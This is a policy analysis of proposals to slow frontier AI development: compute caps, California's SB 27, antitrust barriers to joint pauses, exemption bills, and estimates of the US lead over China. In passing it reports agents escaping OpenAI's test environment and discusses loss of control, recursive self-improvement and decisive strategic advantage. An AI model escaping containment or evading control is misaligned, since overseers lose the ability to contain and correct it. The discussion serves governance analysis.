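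Reserving compute for safety might be worthwhile even if capability research did not slow down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models companies that move compute from customers to safety research and use most of it early. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, this lowers it to 51%, and the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. A 51% chance of catastrophe would still remain, so the result is hardly an argument against doing more. It also depends on how much safety researchers can learn from extra compute, which nobody knows.

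Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a cap with a waiting period, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later. SB 27, a bill that State Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 8 December 2026, would do this. Both limits would start on 1 April 2027, though the bill does not yet specify how strict they would be. The cap would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The state's attorney general could seek daily fines of $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

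The AI Futures Project supports the bill and has advised one of its co-sponsors, but *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) identifies several ways around it. The limits don't apply to models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and better algorithms may already make a new model that small superior to the older, larger ones a company could use under the rule. A start-up below the spending threshold could do research with a leading developer's newest model, and the results might reach the developer. Independent checks of the companies' figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

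### Blocking a model until its developer shows that it is safe

All these limits restrict research whether or not a particular model is dangerous. A government could instead let companies develop at any speed as long as they can show that each model is safe enough. Amodei wants governments to be able to block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable. The block would end when the developer's safeguards were adequate for that risk. He also wants a defined administrative procedure to prevent officials from making arbitrary decisions in secret.

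Lifland and colleagues describe a version in which independent assessors estimate the danger and the law sets a maximum, for example a 1% risk of an existential catastrophe per month. Even this limit would allow a risk of about 11% over a year. They consider this kind of rule the best in the long run because it rewards companies for reducing risk. For instance, companies might all switch to methods that are safer but ten times less efficient, to lower their measured risk.

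The rule would delay only companies that failed to meet the standard, so a careful developer could overtake a careless one. It would also apply to a new entrant as soon as its model became dangerous enough, however little the company had spent. But the regulator would have to know the entrant existed, which gets harder as training becomes cheaper.

The main weakness is that nobody can yet measure these risks reliably. Lifland therefore expects constant disputes, and a hostile or incompetent government could misuse its discretion. He still supports giving the government the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own products. For now he prefers a compute cap, because auditors can count chips more easily than they can estimate the probability of a disaster.

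### Whether to stop now

The AI Futures Project thinks all these measures should come after a pause. Lifland wants companies to stop AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Lifland and colleagues say the government could order a pause with almost no preparation, for example by requiring companies to devote all their compute to customers. Such a pause would also be easier to check than a cap, because auditors would not have to decide how much research was too much.

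Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that a pause would deprive the world of great benefits, and that companies can build AI safely if they are careful. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The AI Futures Project, like Amodei, would restart development rather than lose to China, so the two positions are closer on China than they look. They differ mainly about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe, which no experiment has settled. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would need an international agreement. Even on Amodei's view, a 60-to-90-day wait is too short, and he would have to rely on the agency to extend it or on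 the power to block models. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised the lower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

A single company could also pause without waiting for a law. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) responds to the blogger Scott Alexander's argument against such pauses. In Irving's version, a leading lab announces that it has stopped capability research and moves the researchers to safety and products. It can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. If competitors don't follow, it resumes capability research.

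*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives this idea some support with an economic model in which two profit-seeking companies slow down without government help. The company that is behind always races. The leader moves a certain distance beyond what existing safety methods can handle, then pauses until either those methods or its rival catches up. In the real market, however, several rivals are only a few months behind, so the leader's pause would soon end unless they stopped too. The leader would also have to judge whether they were really responding, and Irving concedes that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.

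## Whether rival companies may lawfully agree to slow down

A long slowdown would need several companies to stop together, and in the United States that may be illegal. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to compete less, even if they all sincerely fear a catastrophe, and some customers have already sued four AI companies.

### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost every business contract restrains somebody, so courts strike down only the unreasonable ones. They usually apply the rule of reason, which means weighing an agreement's harm to competition against any benefit to competition. For example, two drug companies that develop a medicine together may compete less with each other but sell something that neither could have made alone. For a few kinds of agreement, courts instead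 apply the per se rule, which treats the agreement as illegal in itself, whatever the companies' reasons. These include price-fixing and output restrictions, in which competitors agree to make or sell less, usually to raise prices.

A joint pause looks like an output restriction, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that judges ordinarily condemn limits on output as illegal per se "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

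The same case gives AI companies an argument against the per se rule, though a weak one. The NCAA, which governs American college sports, had limited the number of football games that its members could sell to television. The Court did not apply the per se rule, because colleges can't offer a football season unless they agree on some limits, but it still struck the plan down under the rule of reason. AI companies could similarly argue that nobody can offer safe frontier models without common limits. But unlike a football team, which needs an opponent, each lab can build and test a model by itself.

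Under the rule of reason, the companies would still have to persuade the court that safety counts as a benefit. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition produces better results, and that judges could not make an exception for an industry that thought competition too dangerous. The case for a joint pause is uncomfortably similar, since its supporters say that competition makes companies careless. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them, but bad engineering can also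 kill people who never hired the engineer.

### How a credible pause proves an agreement

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to one another. Felstead examines designs by Alaga and Schuett in which a failed safety test triggers a pause. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, even under heavy public pressure, there is little basis for a lawsuit. The training halts at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 appear to have been independent decisions of this kind.

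The legal risk is greater if every company hires the same auditor, whose test results trigger the pauses. One company's failed test then stops another company's work, and a court could treat their separate contracts with the auditor as a single deal, even though no company has signed anything with a competitor. A formal agreement between the companies carries the highest risk, because they promise one another to supply less.

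It can be hard to tell when one company's promise becomes an agreement between companies. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it, and the two would then have an agreement that removed OpenAI from the race. Anthropic's statement in June that it would slow down if others verifiably did the same is also a one-sided promise, at least until another company accepts it.

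Companies trust a joint pause more if it includes firm commitments, a duty to notify the others of dangerous results, inspections, and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these features also give a plaintiff the evidence needed to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The commitment is the agreement itself, the notices show competitors discussing their plans, and the inspection reports show them carrying those plans out. Cartels need penalties too, since each member could gain by secretly selling more than its share.

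Much smaller steps raise the same problem. A recent executive order asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine a new frontier model before release, and officials had reportedly considered 90. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes hypothetical companies that would accept the longer period but don't want to fall behind by doing so alone. If they agreed to allow 90 days, they would be jointly delaying their products.

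A company that loses an antitrust case pays three times the damage it caused. State attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against an arrangement that would probably survive in court. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, told Congress that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation by Chinese labs. The companies have an interest in blaming the law for their failure to cooperate, and Just Security acknowledges that commercial and personal rivalries may also be responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public.

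### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs treat the companies' public statements about pacing as the illegal deal. They say that the coordination began to take shape with the employees' letter in July, and that most of it took place on 12 September, when the other companies' leaders endorsed Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money.

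The plaintiffs object to competitors who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if the companies controlled safety through private agreements that served their own interests.

To win, the plaintiffs must first prove an agreement, and similar behaviour is not enough to prove one. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint that telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories, because each might have decided to do so on its own. The AI companies can argue that their chief executives only expressed opinions. None of them named a rate of progress, and Amodei wrote that the government should first permit the necessary conversations,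 which suggests that he didn't think an agreement existed yet. The plaintiffs can reply that competitors don't need a signed contract to reach an understanding, and that Altman said progress should be slower than it otherwise could be. The July letter is weaker evidence, because it was addressed to the government, and competitors may lawfully lobby together even for rules that would reduce competition.

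The plaintiffs also need to show that the agreement harmed them. If the court applied the per se rule, they would not have to prove that it harmed competition in general, but to collect damages they would still have to show that their subscriptions were worth less because of it. They can cite Anthropic's decision in November to postpone a pre-training run as an example of delay. But Anthropic presented this as its own decision, and the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself.

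The companies did not immediately comment on the suit. Before any trial, a judge must decide whether the complaint plausibly describes an agreement and whether the four plaintiffs can represent the rest of the proposed class. Antitrust class actions often take years, so the case is unlikely to settle the law in time for the slowdown that Amodei wants. It may still affect what executives are willing to say to one another or in public.

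Eleven days after the suit began, the companies signed the White House Accord and agreed to meet regularly about safety standards. President Trump's signature might not protect them if those meetings led to a joint delay. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved.

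### The request for an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Officials would not have to take part in the conversations. Altman answered that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The companies still approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes that exemption as broad.

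The administration has responded by accusing the leading labs of wanting the government to help them keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted that companies could be sincere in asking for more safety rules while also seeking permission to limit development among themselves (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who often criticises technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would grant "the most powerful companies in the history of the world" an antitrust exemption.

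Some critics of the administration agree with it on this point. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and suggest ways to structure safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

Asking for both rules and an exemption is less inconsistent than Ferguson suggests. Legislation takes time, and companies that want everyone to slow down might reasonably ask for permission to begin before it passes. His doubts are more convincing if the companies use an exemption as a substitute for rules, because they could then choose their own limits and drop them whenever they liked.

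Officials also say the market works well as it is. In March, Ryan Baasch of the White House's National Economic Council said concentration did not seem to be a problem, since the country had "at least five frontier AI labs" that kept overtaking one another (Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026)). Ferguson made a similar point in August, and said he worried more about monopolies in chips, power and construction (Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026)). If they are right, an agreement among the labs would remove a lot of competition, which strengthens the legal case against it. But the labs would also have many competitors close behind them who could profit from their restraint.

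### Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies

The charge that AI companies want a slowdown to protect themselves from competition is easiest to understand from their costs. Suppose that five companies each spend $5 billion a year on developing new models, mainly because a company that spent less would lose customers to the other four. If all five agree to halve their spending, they save $12.5 billion a year in total and their relative positions barely change, while customers wait longer for better models. Cartels profit in the same way, and the companies would save just as much if their fears about AI were genuine.

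However, the companies would keep these savings only if nobody else caught up. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, according to Just Security. If the leaders stopped and the followers kept their old speed, customers could soon download free models about as good as the ones the leaders sell. If the leaders slowed to half speed, this would take eight to fourteen months. Going a year without a better model could then be very expensive for the leaders, as OpenAI's stalled revenue suggests. A pause that applied only to the leading companies would therefore mostly help their competitors.

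A rule that bound everyone would help the leaders more. Followers could still catch up with the frontier but couldn't pass it, and companies would have to compete on price, reliability and the number of customers they already had. The largest developers have an advantage in most of these. A cap on research would also free many of their chips to serve customers. Output restrictions usually raise prices, but this one might make existing models cheaper, though customers would lose the better models that research would have produced.

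It also matters what the companies agree to limit. Companies that stop training give up part of their lead, but if they keep training at full speed and jointly limit who may use the results, they could extend it. Just Security considers such an arrangement, in which American companies would at first release their most capable models only to trusted partners, so that Chinese labs had less to distil. American start-ups that were not trusted partners would also have to do without the models, while the leaders could use them for their own research. The entrenchment objection is most convincing here, and a sensible exemption would treat joint limits on release more strictly than joint limits on training.

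Safety rules also cost money, and a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small company's budget. If audits cost every developer $10 million a year, a start-up that spends $50 million a year would use a fifth of its budget on them, while for Anthropic they would equal about 0.025% of what it now spends on compute. Costs that grow with the size of the work, such as OpenAI's extra monitoring, would take roughly the same percentage from a small lab as from a large one. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as SB 27 does, but this creates a loophole.

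The current legal uncertainty has a similar effect, because start-ups are less able to pay lawyers to approve each conversation with a competitor. Six large companies can at least talk through the Frontier Model Forum, which has no start-up members.

A slowdown could even protect competition. If recursive self-improvement would let one lab pull permanently ahead, a rule that slowed every lab down might preserve customers' choice of several labs. Nobody knows how likely such a lead is, but a company that expected to gain it would give up a great deal by agreeing to slow down.

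President Trump asked why the companies wanted rules that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". His description of the rules fits poorly with the accusation that the companies want regulation to keep out competitors, unless they expect the rules to be weak. Mild rules that mostly require paperwork would suit them, but strict limits on training would threaten the growth they need to meet their spending commitments.

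### Guidance, review letters, an exemption or a legal duty

The Justice Department and the FTC could begin by explaining how they would treat cooperation on safety. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines on 23 February 2026 and accepted comments until 21 May (Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026)). Several groups, including the research organisation RAND, asked them to cover AI safety. The agencies had issued nothing on the subject by August, and in November antitrust experts were still calling for guidance.

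The agencies could issue guidelines explaining, for example, when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. But the guidelines would describe only how the agencies meant to enforce the law, and would not stop subscribers or state governments from suing.

A company with a specific plan can request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it expects to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Either can take months, but an urgent safety problem might need an answer in days. Neither prevents private lawsuits. Companies would also have to rely on an Antitrust Division whose leadership has changed. Gail Slater, who ran the division, left in February after less than a year, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). The associate attorney general, Stanley Woodward, later took direct charge without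 Senate consultation or a formal announcement, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*.

Many antitrust experts think these tools are enough. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver implies. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of experts about agreements to slow the release of new capabilities and quoted their answers anonymously. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that agencies could lawfully balance lost competition against safety, given the Professional Engineers decision. If that doubt is justified, existing law has room for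 shared tests and incident reports but probably not for a long joint pause.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, an older law on joint research, doesn't fill this gap because it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. For qualifying research ventures, it guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times as much. Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a particular risk, for a limited time and subject to review.

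A new exemption could go further. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which U.S. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced on 23 July 2026, would let companies share information about six kinds of AI security risk, including weapons development, loss of human control, theft by China and dangerous self-improvement. It would also let companies agree to delay training or releasing models if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

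The sponsors' announcement presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage and doesn't mention agreements to delay training. The bill's supporters include Google, which would benefit from the exemption, and several AI safety groups (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026)). Just Security's article in favour of the bill also comes from people with a stake in it, who developed an earlier version and advised the sponsors.

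Companies relying on this exemption would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a covered risk, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of their action serving any other purpose. This test would be hard to meet if the slowdown also saved the companies billions of dollars. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that failed the test or was likely to increase the risks overall, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

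The safeguards have gaps. Companies could begin a delay as soon as they notified the department, without its approval. The notice would stay secret, so competitors and customers might not know about the agreement. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. It states that the exemption for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or dividing up the market, but it includes no such statement for joint delays and relies on the purpose test to limit them.

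A similar House proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), would require notice to the FTC as well. It would protect companies that exchange information to coordinate a delay, but doesn't explicitly cover an agreement to delay. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. None of these texts would help the companies with the subscribers' lawsuit, because they protect only delays that the companies have reported in advance.

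The table compares the main remedies for companies that want a joint slowdown.

| Remedy | Who can provide it | Protection from private lawsuits | Effect on a company that refuses to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | None | None |
| Business review letter | Justice Department | None | None |
| Narrow exemption | Congress | Yes, if the companies prove their purpose | None |
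| Legal duty to slow down | Congress or a state | Yes, for what the law requires | It must comply or face penalties |

Felstead considers a legal duty the cleanest solution. If a law required every developer to stop at a certain level of capability, each would be obeying the government, and there would be no agreement to challenge. One expert in the Chamber's survey also preferred regulation, arguing that the major developers had already shown they would not put safety first on their own.

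An exemption only permits companies to cooperate, so a company that preferred to race could stay out. A long slowdown therefore probably needs a law that imposes a duty on companies, whether or not Congress changes the antitrust rules. For shorter and more limited cooperation, such as warning one another about a dangerous fault or giving the government another 60 days to test a model, an exemption or even good guidance might be enough. Felstead thought in June that Congress was unlikely to impose a duty soon. SB 27 would impose one through state law, but only on developers within California's jurisdiction.

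## How large the American lead is and what losing it would mean

A law that slowed every American developer would leave Chinese companies free to carry on. How long the United States could safely keep such a law depends on how far behind those companies are and on what would happen if they caught up. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American models available to the public. The consequences of losing that lead are far less certain, because they depend on what much more capable AI could do for whoever had it first.

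### How to measure a lead in months

The usual way to measure the lead is to find when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points on the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so the lead was about three months.

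The size of the gap depends on the day you measure it. It was 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot made the model available to customers on its own servers, and 64 days on 4 November, when it released the weights. The gap then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. A single measurement therefore can't show whether China is catching up. Raschka also compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is only a rough substitute for comparing China with the United States. It works because the best open-weight model is Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

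Someone planning a slowdown needs a different number, which is how long the follower would take to reach the leader's present level. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the forward-looking gap. If D is the gap in points on some index, then

backward-looking gap = D / leader's speed

forward-looking gap = D / follower's speed

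Chinese companies' lag in months equals the time they would need to match today's American models only if both sides improve equally fast. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, or eight points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to scaling01, models from the Chinese company Moonshot were improving by 13.8 points a year, and at that rate Moonshot would need seven months to gain eight points. If American companies stopped completely, their lead might therefore last nearly twice as long as the four-month lag suggests.

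But that is a forecast, and followers can speed up. In July, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match the general ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, between late December 2026 and March 2027. A Chinese model reached that level sooner, at least in hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a successor from June, on three simulated computer networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

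### What the estimates of 2026 found

The most thorough comparisons come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier. It ran nine sets of tests in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. From the results it estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, assuming that the model solves the task with probability

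p = 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ))

On CAISI's scale, every 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about thirteen times DeepSeek's.

The next leading Chinese model came from another company, Z.ai. CAISI (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier in hacking. Moonshot, which according to CAISI had made the best Chinese model of November 2025, retook the lead in July with Kimi K3, so China's position evidently doesn't depend on a single company.

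Kimi K3 caused the sharpest disagreement about the size of the lead. It beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at programming web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. A week later, however, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in two tests. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs Chrome, it never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

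The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attacking. An ordinary criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

By October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking. It scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That put it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the newest American models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

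| Published in 2026 | Chinese model | What the tests covered | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields (CAISI) | 8 months |
| July | GLM-5.2 | General ability (CAISI) | 6 months |
| July | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (scaling01) | 1.2–1.6 months |
| July | Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index (scaling01) | 4.4–5.3 months |
| October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking (Barry) | 6–7 months |
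| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 3 months |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking (AISI) | About 5 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from what each index measures. Short programming problems and tasks for agents make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and scaling01 regards that index as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability. Results can differ even between two indexes from the same company. Kimi K3.1 Pro initially ranked above Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). On the company's Progress Index, it was only level with Fable 5.1.

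A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer measure how much they differ. In CAISI's comparison, four models of very different strength all scored between 93% and 96% on problems from a Princeton mathematics contest. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. If the same tests are used year after year, the gap appears to close because more of the tests become saturated as models improve. SemiAnalysis tries to avoid this by using different tests for different periods and setting each period's best result to 100.

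Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests by training on similar problems. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of tests and finds open-weight models four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Tuning would explain the difference, though the private tests may also happen to cover skills in which these models are weaker.

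A developer can get a similar effect by choosing which results to publish. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of two months, while CAISI found one of eight months. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, and 24 of them involved images or agents. None of the 35 covered hacking or biology, and few covered mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than an OpenAI model that was seven months old.

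CAISI also has an interest, because it belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its estimate is therefore more credible than DeepSeek's, although it is now old. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately weakened the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. This biases the hacking results, so the model's general ability may be closer to the frontier than AISI's comparison suggests.

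### Models that the public has not seen

All these estimates compare released models, but American companies have kept back some of their best ones. Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Selected organisations got it on 7 April, and the public got a model of about the same strength, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. For three and a half months, anyone who looked only at public models underestimated what Anthropic had.

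When Kimi K3 appeared in July, the analyst scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Claude Fable 5.1 came out less than seven weeks later, which fits that guess. Scaling01 thinks the companies were holding models back because the law on releasing dangerous ones was unclear. Scaling01 also thinks the companies' longer safety tests could add another month to the true lead.

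However, adding three and a half months to every estimate would ignore the unreleased models that Chinese companies have too. The true lead is probably longer than the public one, but outsiders can't tell by how much. The difference matters little to customers, but it would matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself, because companies can use their unreleased models for research.

### The argument from decisive strategic advantage

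A lead of a few months sounds modest for something that Treasury Secretary Bessent thinks would make everything else irrelevant. His view makes more sense if the winner's advantage would be enormous and permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the authors of *Racing to the Precipice*, called this a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant an advantage in technology and other resources large enough for one project to dominate the world. Applied to the United States and China, the argument has four steps:

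1. At some level of capability, AI would let its owner overpower every rival, for example by inventing weapons or disabling other countries' defences.
2. The first country to reach that level could use its advantage before anyone else got there, and then keep the others down.
3. That country would control its AI.
4. Chinese dominance would be so bad that avoiding it justifies the risks of hurrying.

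Critics can doubt that there is any such level, because AI does not improve evenly. Kimi K3 was among the best models in the world at building web pages but far behind at mathematics and hacking. If this continues, each country may lead in some fields and trail in others. Defenders of the argument can reply that the ability to do AI research matters most, because a lab can use it to improve its AI at everything else. Kimi K3 was also at the frontier in writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Researchers need kernels for their experiments, so the model's weakness in mathematics is less reassuring than it looks.

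A country that crossed the threshold would have a decisive advantage only if its lead lasted longer than the time it needed to turn a better model into lasting dominance. A cyberattack might take days, but building factories, drones and missile defences takes years. China also has nuclear weapons, so a country that wanted to dominate it would have to find a way to prevent retaliation. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and the Soviet Union still built its own. But the United States chose not to use its bombs to prevent this, and a more ruthless government might choose differently. Very capable AI might also shorten the time needed for dominance, for instance by designing weapons that are quicker to build.

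L has usually been short. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Followers can see what is possible, hire people who know how it works and distil the leaders' models. These short gaps are good evidence that a commercial lead doesn't last, but weaker evidence about a project that keeps its best model secret, since outsiders can't distil a model they can't use, although spies could still steal it.

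The third step is the most doubtful one for anybody who takes the incidents of summer 2026 seriously. OpenAI could not keep its agents inside a test environment. If a company loses control of a far more capable system, its country gains nothing by having built it first, and the rest of the world suffers too. Amodei answers that somebody will build such AI anyway, so the more careful side should get there first. This is a reason to want a lead and use it to work on safety, but not to use the whole lead to get further ahead.

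### Comparing Chinese dominance with the risk of hurrying

The harm from authoritarian AI would be grave even if it affected only one country. A dictator relies on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to shoot. AI could do much of their work and watch everybody else, which might make such a government almost impossible to remove. But a government can oppress its own citizens with models that are six months old, so the American lead does little to protect them. The lead matters more for what one country can do to others.

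How much risk is worth taking to prevent Chinese dominance depends on how much safety a delay would buy. Suppose that hurrying guarantees an American win but brings a 20% chance of catastrophe. Slowing down reduces this to 10%, but China then wins with probability q, and its AI also has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Give American success a value of 1, catastrophe 0 and Chinese success v. Slowing down is better if

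0.9(1 − q) + 0.8vq > 0.8

If Chinese dominance is as bad as a catastrophe (v = 0), Americans should still slow down as long as q is below 11%. If it is half as good as American success (v = 0.5), they should slow down as long as q is below 20%. But if slowing down reduces the risk only from 20% to 19%, the limits fall to about 1% and 2%.

The numbers are invented, but they show why a slowdown without a plan for the extra time is hard to defend. The case for hurrying weakens, though, if hurrying does not guarantee an American win or if the American winner might also abuse its power.

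### How self-improvement changes a small lead

The strongest reason to think a few months matter is that recursive self-improvement could let AI advance further in each month. Suppose the leader's next generation of AI takes six months to develop, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before because better AI does the research. The follower begins three months later. The table shows when each would finish each generation, in months from the leader's start.

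| Generation | Leader | Follower at the same speed | Follower at half the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 24 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 14.3 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 14.6 | 26.3 |

A follower moving at the same speed as the leader always stays three months behind. At first that gap means a slightly worse product, but when the leader finishes its fifth generation, the follower has finished only its first. The follower still gets the fifth generation three months later, so the leader gains a permanent advantage only if it can use those three months to stop the follower.

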